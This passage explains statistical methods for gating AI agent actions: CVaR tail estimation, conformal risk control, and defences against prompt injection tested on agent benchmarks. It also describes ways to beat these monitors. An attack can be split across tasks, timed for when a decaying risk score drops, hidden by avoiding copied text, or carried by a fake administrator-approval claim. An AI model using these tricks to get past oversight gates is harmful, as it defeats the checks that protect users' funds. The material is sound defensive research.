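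Each trained robot ran for 100 episodes, and its ten highest-cost episodes were averaged. Across nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task, that average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one combination had a mean cost within the budget. It used constrained policy optimization, and its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also did little of its task, earning a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms on the same task.

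Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint, including two that targeted the tail directly. In 17 tested settings on one navigation task, none brought the tail within budget, and reward fell almost to zero as the penalties increased. Results were better for walking and running robots, where one method kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of four tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control is feasible when a robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. However, all the successes were on locomotion tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most results are also based on three training runs.

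A strict enough limit on the average loss can control the tail. Losses are never negative, so the worst fraction *a* of episodes can't contain more than the total loss, and CVaRₐ is at most the mean divided by *a*. A mean of 2.5 violations would guarantee that the worst tenth of episodes average no more than 25. For the robots, Tetteh and Fleming report that the average over the worst tenth of episodes was up to 10.2 times the overall mean, slightly above the maximum of ten, presumably because they rounded the mean. In that case (a mean of 20 and a tail average of 204), nearly all the violations occurred in the worst tenth of episodes.

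### When the sample misses the worst loss

Suppose the firm labels 1,000 randomly chosen payments to estimate its CVaR at 1%. The chance that none of them contains a $50,000 error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Such a sample would typically contain nine $100 errors, so its ten worst payments would average $90, compared with the true figure of $5,090. The chance of exactly one large error is also 37%, and the estimate is then close to the true figure. The remaining 26% of samples contain two or more, which makes the estimate at least $10,000. The firm would need to label about 3,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing even one large error.

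*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this problem in a wider procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy. The procedure, READY, uses one set of cases to choose the cheapest human-review policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy, unchanged, on other cases. In a study of 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The policy sent audits to review when the agent's stated confidence was low, so the amount of review depended on how well that confidence identified wrong answers.

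READY also has an optional test for workflows in which some failures are much worse than others. The user fixes a loss function, a tail fraction and a maximum acceptable CVaR before seeing the test results. The procedure estimates CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, then bootstraps an upper confidence bound by repeatedly sampling the test cases with replacement and recalculating CVaR for each sample. Related cases, such as those of one customer, are sampled as a group. The policy passes only if the upper bound is within the limit. Chatrath and colleagues also report how many cases contribute to the tail, and if the data can't support a precise enough bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence". For example, a 1% tail of their 750 audits would contain only seven or eight cases.

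This rule is sensible, but the bootstrap can make a bad sample look precise. If the firm's 1,000 payments contain no $50,000 error, no bootstrap sample will contain one either. The worst ten payments in every draw would average at most $100, so the upper bound would be close to the estimate and about fifty times too low. The firm would have to rely on the count of tail cases to detect the problem, but the procedure sets no minimum count.

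A safer bound uses the largest loss that could have occurred. If none of 1,000 payments contains a large error, we can be 95% confident that such errors occur in less than about 0.3% of payments. At $50,000 each, they could raise the CVaR at 1% to roughly 0.003 × 50,000/0.01 = $15,000. The sample is therefore compatible with a CVaR of either $90 or $15,000. This calculation works for payments because each has a stated amount, but a deletion with unknown dependents has no obvious maximum loss.

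Learning a gate from limited data creates a further risk. Suppose a firm retrains its gate every month. In half the months, the data produce a lax gate, which leaves each payment with a 2% chance of losing $10,000. In the other months, they produce a strict gate, which prevents all losses. At a tail fraction of 1%, the two gates have CVaRs of $10,000 and zero, which average $5,000. But across all months, 1% of payments lose $10,000, so the overall CVaR is $10,000. Expected loss is $100 per payment whether it is averaged over the two gates or calculated across all months.

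Besbes and Rieger call this difference the sample-risk premium. They compared the tail risk of learned policies with that of an ideal policy that knows the true distribution. In their numerical examples, which included a stock-ordering problem, the premium made up about 74–97% of the learned policies' excess tail risk. Evaluating only the gate produced by one training set would leave out this premium.

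### Extrapolating from moderately large losses

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate the frequency and size of larger ones. The usual procedure chooses a high cut-off *u* and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts *y* by which losses exceed it:

Pr(*L* − *u* > *y*, given *L* > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is in dollars, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the tail thins. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential *e*^(−*y*/σ). A theorem justifies using this family of curves for a wide range of distributions, provided the cut-off is high enough.

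Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the resulting estimate of CVaR. With *s* = Pr(*L* > *u*)/*a*, and for a shape other than zero,

CVaRₐ ≈ *u* + [σ/(1 − ξ)] · [1 + (*s*^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs lose more than $1,000, and the fitted scale is $2,000. To estimate the average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs, we set *s* to 50. A shape of 0.2 gives about $18,300, and a shape of 0.4 gives about $35,800. An error of 0.2 in the shape can therefore nearly double the estimate, and the shape is hard to estimate from a few dozen large losses.

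The formula requires a shape below 1, because otherwise the average loss in the tail is infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate the shape from the mean and variance of the excesses, which requires a shape below ½. Raising the cut-off makes the generalized Pareto approximation better but leaves fewer cases to fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the cut-off using a series of statistical tests, and they note that passing such a test doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed form.

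They tested the method on hedging, which here means trading to offset possible losses on a financial option. They trained neural networks to minimise CVaR in the worst 0.1% of simulated markets, estimating it either from the fitted tail or as the plain average of the worst cases. On 100,000 ordinary market paths, there was no clear difference between the two, with a mean error of −1.31 for both. On 3,000 paths selected for extreme price movements, the fitted tail lowered the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest error from 114.27 to 84.36. The advantage persisted when they reduced the training set from 400,000 paths to 50,000. But the worst 0.1% of 50,000 paths still contains 50 paths, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the largest losses are missing from the training data.

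Extrapolating from observed losses would fail on a sample of invoices with nine $100 errors and no larger ones, because the sample gives no indication that $50,000 errors exist. Extrapolation assumes that the losses in the sample and the larger ones outside it belong to the same smooth tail, but mistyped amounts and fraudulent account numbers may well have different tails.

### Forecasting the worst score

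A gate's risk scores can contain information about the tail even when no harm has occurred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method scores each test input by how close the system came to failure, plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends a straight line through them.

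For example, suppose that among 999 tool calls the tenth-highest score is 4 and the highest is 6. The method treats these as the scores that one call in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed. If a line through these two points also fits the other high scores, the score rises by 2 for each tenfold increase in rarity, and the method forecasts that one call in a million will score above 12. The gate's owner would still need to estimate the loss that such a score implies.

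The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test inputs include the kinds that produce the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models.

They therefore fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate. During training they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test sample and a large simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from prompts designed to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none and the deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error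 on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 when the model was trained only to leak less.

In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding any traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward (15).

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this in their main experiments by using only the training signals that would lower a risk score. A variant that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

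The method requires access to the model's weights and a large set of scored inputs for training, so a firm that rents its agent's model through an online service normally could not train it this way. The largest model trained with the method had 8 billion parameters, and the main test distributions were artificial.

### Sampling risky cases more often

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by collecting more cases likely to fail, then weighting them to correct for the oversampling. If case *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in normal use and *Q*(*x*) in the sample, its weight is *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

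Suppose 2% of invoices are for more than $10,000, and one in 20 of these large invoices has a $50,000 error. No other invoices have errors of that size. The firm labels 500 large invoices and 500 of the rest. Each large invoice gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The sample contains about 25 of the $50,000 errors, while a random sample of 1,000 invoices would contain one on average. After weighting, the 25 errors contribute the correct amount to the estimated mean loss per payment, 25 × 50,000 × 0.04/1,000 = $50.

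The method works here because the firm knows where the expensive errors are. If those errors were among the small invoices, the new sample would contain only about half as many of them as a random sample. The firm also needs to know how common each kind of case is in normal use, or the weights will be wrong. Labelling old invoices is harmless, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. If an agent has access to real accounts, such tests need to be run in a simulation.

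Bourigault and colleagues apply a similar idea to the separate steps of a workflow. Complete runs spend most of their calls on steps that have little effect on the worst outcomes. Their method, tail-influence sampling, is for workflows that an evaluator can restart at a chosen step, for instance by reconstructing a review prompt with a particular answer and level of confidence. It has three stages:

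1. Take a small pilot sample of equal size from every step and use it to model the whole workflow.
2. For each step *g*, calculate σ_g, the standard deviation of the effect that one sample from that step has on the CVaR estimate.
3. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to σ_g, and spread a small share equally so that no step goes without.

The variance of the final estimate is approximately Σ σ_g²/*n*_g, where *n*_g is the number of samples from step *g*. Dividing the samples in proportion to σ_g minimises this variance. If two steps have σ_g values of 1 and 3, they get 25% and 75% of the samples that remain after the equal share.

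A pilot can miss a rare failure and assign too few samples to the step that causes it. Bourigault and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments with language models. They added an "anchored" version, which averages each step's calculated share of the samples with a share based on how often the workflow visits that step. This protects steps that are common but underestimated. A step that is rarely visited and appears harmless in the pilot can still get too few samples.

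On CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, tail-influence sampling had a mean squared error 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same amount of sampling, and 41% lower than that of sampling by visit frequency. In workflows where a language model reviews answers to financial questions in six calls, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the error of the anchored version.

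The theory assumes a fixed agent with a limited set of possible states. It also requires the edge of the tail to fall inside a group of equal outcomes. The invoices don't meet this second condition when the tail fraction is 1%, because the edge falls exactly between the payments that lose nothing and those that lose $100.

### A planning gate that checked too little

Even with correct probabilities, adding CVaR to a gate's objective can make the worst outcomes worse. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, describes a gate that decides whether an agent should act now or investigate first. It values an action with return *R* as

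(1 − μ) · E[*R*] − μ · CVaR(−*R*),

where μ is the weight on tail risk. The gate's default setting applies this formula to the final action and takes an ordinary average over the possible results of an investigation. An alternative, called the nested setting, applies the formula at every step.

In an example from Sengupta, conditions are safe with a probability of 90% and risky otherwise. Acting gains 1 in safe conditions and loses 1 in risky ones, and waiting gains nothing. The agent can first run a check, which reduces the payoff by 0.02 and returns either "calm" or "alarm". It returns "calm" 90% of the time in safe conditions and 50% of the time in risky ones. With μ = 0.5 and a tail fraction of 20%, acting immediately is worth 0.40. A calm reading has a probability of 86% and raises the value of acting to 0.651. After an alarm, the agent waits. Under the default gate, checking is worth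 0.86 × 0.651 − 0.02 = 0.54, so the agent checks first. The nested gate also penalises the difference in value between the two readings. This lowers the value of checking to 0.358, which is less than 0.40, so the agent acts without checking.

Sengupta then compared the settings on 300 randomly generated problems. Each had a rare bad state, a bold action that lost heavily in that state, safer alternatives, and two or three costly sensors. The effect of the nested setting depended on the risk weight:

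- With μ = 0.25, it made the tail worse. The average return in the worst 10% of cases fell by about 0.10, and the chance of losing at least half the maximum amount rose by a third.
- With μ = 0.5, it improved the average return in the worst 5% of cases by 0.024 to 0.040, depending on how far ahead the gate planned, and reduced the overall mean by 0.027 to 0.037. With a tail fraction of 20% there was no detectable change in either.
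- With μ = 1 and a tail fraction of 5%, the gate always waited.

The lowest weight was harmful because it discouraged checks but was too small to discourage the bold action. The agent then took that action without the information that might have stopped it.

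## Choosing the threshold

Sengupta's gate compared the cost of a check with the value of the information it returned. A similar comparison gives a threshold for a single call. Suppose a review costs *c* and catches every error, and a wrong call loses *L*. If a call has probability *p* of causing harm, running it directly costs *pL* on average, and sending it to review costs *c*. Running it directly is therefore cheaper when *p* is below *c*/*L*. If a review costs $4, the threshold is 4% for a payment that could lose $100 and 0.008% for one that could lose $50,000.

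The rule comes from work on the reject option, which lets a classifier hand a case on instead of labelling it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived an optimal rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the rates of error and rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule for two classes, which has two cut-offs. The classifier decides alone when the probability is very low or very high, and rejects the cases in between. A gate using this rule blocks a call without review when the probability of harm is above the upper cut-off. If blocking a correct payment costs $40 and a review costs $4, blocking outright is cheaper once the chance of harm exceeds 90%.

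Reviews miss some errors. If a review misses a share *r* of them, sending a call to review costs *c* + *prL*, and the threshold rises to *c*/[(1 − *r*)*L*]. A reviewer who misses one error in five raises the two thresholds to 5% and 0.01%. A less accurate reviewer therefore gets fewer cases, because each review prevents less loss on average.

The cost rule can be useful even without a learned score. In the invoice example, 200 of the 10,000 monthly invoices are for more than $10,000, and they contain all ten of the $50,000 errors. The average expected loss is $2,500 for a large invoice and about 92 cents for a small one. At $4 a review, the firm should check every large invoice and no small ones. That costs $800 in reviews and leaves $9,000 in losses from small invoices, while checking everything would cost $40,000. The gate from the earlier table, which stops 288 payments and misses ten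 errors, would cost less only if none of those ten were $50,000 errors.

To improve on this, a learned score would have to identify small invoices with a risk above 4%, or large ones with a risk below 0.008%. The second is very hard, since 0.008% is one payment in 12,500. The cost rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability is on, but a trained model gives an estimate of that probability. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for estimated scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites studies on real datasets in which thresholds derived from a classifier's error rates worked better.

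### Conformal risk control

A firm can also start from a risk budget, as CASEL does, and let labelled cases determine the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a procedure that works with any scoring model, however badly calibrated. Applied to a gate, it has five steps:

1. Fix the scoring model and collect *n* labelled cases that played no part in training it.
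2. Choose a budget α for the chance that the gate accepts a harmful action.
3. For each possible threshold *t*, count the harmful cases with scores at or below *t*. Call this number *k*(*t*).
4. Pick the highest *t* for which [*k*(*t*) + 1]/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.
5. If no threshold qualifies, send every action to the fallback.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a budget of 0.2%, *k* + 1 can be at most 2.002, so the gate may accept at most one of the harmful calibration cases. Suppose ten of the cases are harmful and the lowest scores among them are 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.5%. The threshold can then rise to just below 0.9%. The harmful case with a score of 0.9% sets this limit, and the 990 harmless cases affect only the number of false alarms. Even if the gate accepts no harmful cases, the left-hand side is 1/1,001, so the firm can't certify a budget smaller than that unless the gate stops everything.

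To prove the bound, suppose the firm also knew the new action's label and chose the highest threshold at which at most a share α of all *n* + 1 cases were both harmful and accepted. Under exchangeability, the new action is equally likely to be any of those cases, so its chance of being harmful and accepted would be at most α. In practice, the firm doesn't know this label, so it adds one to the count as if the new action were harmful and accepted. It therefore never picks a higher threshold than it would if it knew the label. A lower threshold can't let through more harm, so the bound still holds.

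The last step fails if stopping an action can do harm. A blocked payment might incur a penalty, or a blocked clean-up might leave a decrypted file on a disk. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. They restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the gate very conservative unless such harms are uncommon.

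*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the method's proof into two parts. The first shows that the procedure is stable when its loss only moves in one direction. The second shows that stability is enough to control risk, so other stable procedures can control risk too. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the original assumptions and constructs an improvement to any valid procedure of this kind.

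### What the budget limits

The budget limits the probability that a new action is both accepted and harmful. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the gate accepts, and from the share of accepted actions that are harmful. If 1% of actions are harmful, a budget of 0.2% allows a miss rate of up to 20%. If only 0.1% are harmful, a gate that accepts every action meets the same budget. If a gate accepts only 1% of actions, a 0.2% budget allows up to a fifth of the accepted actions to be harmful.

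The guarantee is also an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new case, but a firm normally has only one calibration set. With 1,000 independent cases and a threshold just below the second-lowest harmful score, the true risk would exceed 0.2% for about 41% of calibration sets and 0.4% for about 9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread in an experiment on outlining polyps in medical images. They used 1,000 calibration images and set a 10% budget for the missed share of each polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded the budget.

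### Bounds with a stated confidence

A firm that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a high-probability bound. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) chooses a threshold whose true risk is within the budget α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Its simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires the observed risk on the *n* calibration examples to stay below α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)). *Learn then Test* (2021) runs a statistical test at each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of tests, since each test is another chance to approve an unsafe threshold by luck.

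Suppose the firm considers 20 thresholds and wants 90% confidence that all its conclusions hold. Dividing the 10% chance of error by 20 leaves 0.5% for each threshold. At one of them, the gate accepts 10,000 independent calibration cases and none is harmful. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 200/20,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the firm could claim only that at most 1.6% of accepted actions are harmful. The exact binomial bound is the rate *p* at which 10,000 cases with no harmful action would still have a 0.5% probability. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005 gives about 0.05%, roughly one-thirtieth of Hoeffding's bound.

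Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than rare failures do. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's tighter bound for all bounded losses.

Guaranteeing a risk limit with high confidence takes more data. With 1,000 cases, no failures and a single threshold chosen in advance, the exact 90% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.23%. The firm therefore couldn't certify a 0.2% budget at 90% confidence, although conformal risk control would have allowed one failure. It would need about 1,150 cases without a failure. To show that a group of $50,000 payments is below the cost rule's 0.008% threshold, it would need about 29,000 such cases.

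### A budget for each kind of argument

A low average can hide failures in one argument of a call. For example, an attacker who plants text in an invoice email may need to change only the account in a payment, not the amount or any message. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, therefore set a separate threshold for each role an argument can play. A "target" is where an action goes, such as a payee account or a recipient. Other roles include credentials, commands and content. An argument is violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

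If a fraction *p*ᵣ of all fields has a given role, an average violation rate of α allows a rate of up to α/*p*ᵣ in that role, because every violation could fall there. Targets made up about 12% of fields in Rahman and colleagues' data, so an average budget of 1% would permit violations in about 8% of targets. Rahman and colleagues also prove that a gate calibrated only on the average loss can't guarantee a rate of at most α in that role unless it cuts its budget to α*p*ᵣ, here 0.12%. The gate would then block harmless work even if no attack ever touched a target.

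Their method has four steps:

1. Label each field in a set of clean and attacked runs as violated or not, and give it a score from 0 to 1. The score is the field's similarity to untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request, rescaled.
2. Count the calibration fields *n*ᵣ for each role. If 1/(*n*ᵣ + 1) is above the role's budget, pool the role with other high-risk ones.
3. Apply conformal risk control to each role or pool separately to get its threshold.
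4. At run time, allow fields at or below their threshold. Restore any other field to a trusted value if one exists, and otherwise withhold it or escalate.

For a high-probability guarantee, they replace the average in step 3 with an exact binomial bound and divide the permitted chance of error among the groups. They don't need to correct for the number of thresholds, because the chance that a field is both violated and allowed never falls as the threshold increases. In contrast, the harmful share of accepted actions, as in the 20-threshold example, can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

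The calculation treats fields as independent. If an agent copies one account number into several calls of the same run, those fields may all be wrong together, so *n*ᵣ overstates the evidence. Rahman and colleagues recommend counting runs instead of fields in such cases, though they count every field in their main results.

### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that agents read. They recorded runs by six models released in 2024 and 2025, then applied the gates to the recordings. The table gives averages over the six models. The first three gates are simplified stand-ins for other kinds of defence.

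| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed, flagged calls rejected | Tasks completed, trusted values restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Block whole actions | 1.0% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 27.2% |
| Trust labels on fields | 2.1% | 30.4% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Fixed threshold on arguments | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Conformal, whole actions | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
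| Conformal, by role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Control by role stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields, while the fixed threshold let through a few attacks and left far more of the work intact. The comparison with conformal control of whole actions is uneven, because Rahman and colleagues gave that method a budget of 10% and the role-based one only 1% or 2%. In a separate test, single-threshold methods calibrated to a 1% budget for targets either exceeded it, with target violations of up to 21.2%, or reduced task completion on one model to 0.4%, under various weightings of the loss. Control by role kept target violations at or below 0.3%, with 9.4–14.9% of tasks completed.

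InjecAgent is the clearest case of a misleading average. With GPT-4o-mini and a 10% budget for whole actions, the gate allowed violations in only 2.9% of all fields, well within the budget, yet it allowed every attacked target. With control by role, it allowed none of the attacked targets.

The role-based guarantee depends on how common attacks are, and a low attack rate can make its budget meaningless. In the AgentDojo data, attackers had tampered with 85–94% of the target fields. If only 1% of payee accounts in a firm's traffic were under attack, a gate could let every attack through and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues solve this by calibrating only on attacked fields, which limits the share of attacks that succeed regardless of how common they are. This method requires the firm to have enough examples of attacks.

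Even in this attack-heavy data, credentials were too rare to certify separately. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% budget, but only 0 to 22 credential fields per split. The smallest budget the credential fields could support, averaged over splits, ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% budget possible for the group. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the group's average, so pooling partly reintroduces the problem the method addresses. A separate 1% bound with 95% confidence would need about 300 credential fields, and all six models together had about 91.

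### Frozen thresholds under changed conditions

The guarantee no longer holds when the scores come from a different distribution than the calibration scores, but the thresholds may still work. Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and applied them to eight new combinations of attack and model, with a 2% budget for targets. Over 20 random repetitions, control by role met the budget in all eight, while the fixed threshold on arguments met it in 61% of cases on average.

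This result came more from separating the roles than from the conformal calibration. Fixed thresholds for each role also met the budget every time without the conformal correction, while a single conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of cases. When Rahman and colleagues recalibrated on the new conditions, conformal thresholds met the budget in 97.5% of cases and uncorrected ones in 89.4%. Both did slightly worse than the frozen thresholds, perhaps because recalibration let the gate use more of its budget.

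They also calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth. Frozen conformal thresholds, set separately for each role, met the 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, with at most 1.5% of targets violated, but they interfered with 42.2% of harmless fields. Fixed thresholds for each role met the budget in 19 combinations, and a single conformal threshold met it in 12.

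The score relies on overlap between a field and untrusted text, so attacks that avoid copying text were harder to detect. When the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the untrusted text, the AUROC of one version of the score fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than chance. The fixed threshold then allowed violations on an average of 4.8% of targets, and on 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating by role kept violations within budget, at 0.04%, even though the score was nearly useless, but the gate then interfered with 84% of harmless fields. In another test, the attacker chose the least detectable of several successful prompts from unfamiliar families. The fixed threshold allowed violations on 3.6–6.5% of targets, and control by role allowed none.

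If such a change shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of *d*, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than *d*, the risk is at most α + *d*. This bound is rarely tight enough to be useful. Rahman and colleagues added noise to the scores and found that violations under fixed thresholds by role exceeded the 2% budget at a distance of about 0.41, where the bound would be 43%. They suggest using the measured distance to decide when to recalibrate, but its correlation with the violation rate was only 0.10 for those thresholds. Wrong role labels also weaken the method. Target violations reached 1.9% with 10% of labels wrong and 4.5% with 30% wrong.

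The method checks only field values, so an agent can still pick the wrong tool, skip a necessary step, make calls in a dangerous order or leak data through a low-risk field. And since the gates ran on recordings, the results don't include what an agent would have done after a block.

### Small risks over many actions

A low risk per action can add up to a high risk over a long run. In the invoice example, 1% of payments are wrong and the gate misses 10% of those, so the risk is 0.1% per payment. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one missed error in 1,000 payments is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Similarly, *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that faces one attack per run, with a defence that stops 95% of attacks, is more likely than not to be compromised within 14 runs.

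The compounding formula assumes that failures are independent. If all the payments relied on one account number, as in the earlier trajectory example, the chance of any failure would stay at 0.1%. Wu and colleagues show that the formula still gives a lower bound without independence, provided that the chance of compromise is at least ε on every run, whatever happened before. They add that this condition does not hold for a deterministic guard, which blocks the same attack each time. In their tests of a defence that resets after each run, the share of compromised episodes rose from 2.9% after five runs to 6.2% after ten, then stayed there through run 20.

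### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies the limits of gates under several sets of assumptions. The first assumes that the gate always gets correct answers to the questions in its policy, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. The gate must block every violation without disturbing any compliant run. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly those policies whose violations become visible after finitely many actions and whose state it can track. For example, it can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, but not a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it has to allow or block the payment before it is clear whether the confirmation will come.

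Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine in advance whether a given policy will ever block anything. But a program can do this for a restricted language that covers spending caps, quotas and revoked permissions.

Next, Ray allows the judge to make errors but assumes that its decisions don't affect what the agent proposes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the lowest false alarm rate that any combination of rules or models using the same information can achieve at each miss rate. These pairs of rates form a curve, and choosing a threshold picks a point on it. Getting below the curve requires more information, such as the account number on file.

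To limit the risk of a whole run of *H* actions to δ, Ray applies conformal risk control to harmful examples only and sets the miss rate at δ/*H*. The risks of the steps then add up to at most δ, even if failures are dependent. This assumes that harmful calibration cases are exchangeable with the harmful actions the gate will meet. For a 5% risk over 100 actions, the miss rate must be 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 harmful examples. The alternative is to calibrate on whole runs, as ToolChain-CRC also does, and count a run as a failure if the gate would have accepted any harmful action in it. In principle, 19 runs without a failure are then enough for a 5% risk limit, provided that new runs are exchangeable with them.

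Calibrating on too few attacks can make a threshold too strict, as Ray's experiment shows. He had 23 judges score 132 instructions, 35 of them attacks, and repeatedly split the instructions into a calibration half and a test half. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This was inevitable because each calibration half had only 17 or 18 attacks, and even with 18, the lowest target that can be met without blocking everything is 1/19, or 5.3%. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

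The theory changes again when a block affects the agent's next proposal. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Their ungated runs produce the same logs, so a firm can't predict a gate's full effect from such logs alone. A firm could compute the best policy if the possible states and the agent's responses were finite in number and fully known, but real agents don't come with that information.

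Live tests confirmed that blocking can cause failures. Over 949 episodes, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For a lighter gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

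An attacker who can alter what the judge reads weakens the guarantee further. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound for the whole run becomes δ + *H*η. Over 100 actions, an η of one percentage point pushes the bound above 1, which makes it useless. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the judges' input, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. A firm can compensate by calibrating to δ/*H* − η, but only if it has verified that η is less than δ/*H*.

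### Limiting the number of failures

Wu and colleagues study agents that work through many tasks unattended, with defences that reset between tasks. They prove that if an attack is split across several tasks so that everything a monitor sees has the same distribution as in harmless work, the monitor's detection rate equals its false alarm rate. A more capable monitor doesn't help, but evidence beyond what the monitor sees might, such as a record that someone already rejected the request. The result requires the observations to match exactly, and the reset alone doesn't guarantee that.

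If a risk score decays as it carries over from task to task, an attacker can wait until it falls below the threshold. Suppose an alert raises the score to 0.8, the gate blocks at 0.5 or above, and the score falls by 30% per task. The score is 0.56 after one quiet task and 0.39 after two. When Wu and colleagues tested these values, no attacks succeeded after one quiet task, but 97% succeeded after two. Their system, LoopHarness, stops the decay once an agent's activity breaks one of a set of explicit rules.

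They also bound the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the agent runs:

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*q*.

Here *B* is the number of rule-breaking actions that triggers a halt, and *m* is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one round of work. Some unauthorised actions break no recorded rule, and *q* is the minimum chance that a separate checker detects a round containing such an action and halts the agent. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the bound is 8. Lowering *q* to 0.1 raises the bound to 24.

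The proof assumes that every irreversible call passes through one gate that counts it, that nothing can lower the count, and that *q* holds after any history of attacks. The last assumption is the hardest to justify. In an adaptive attack test, LoopHarness stopped at least 50.8% of attempts in every variant, but Wu and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct estimate of *q*. The bound also limits only the number of actions, not their size, so eight unauthorised payments of $50,000 each would be within it.

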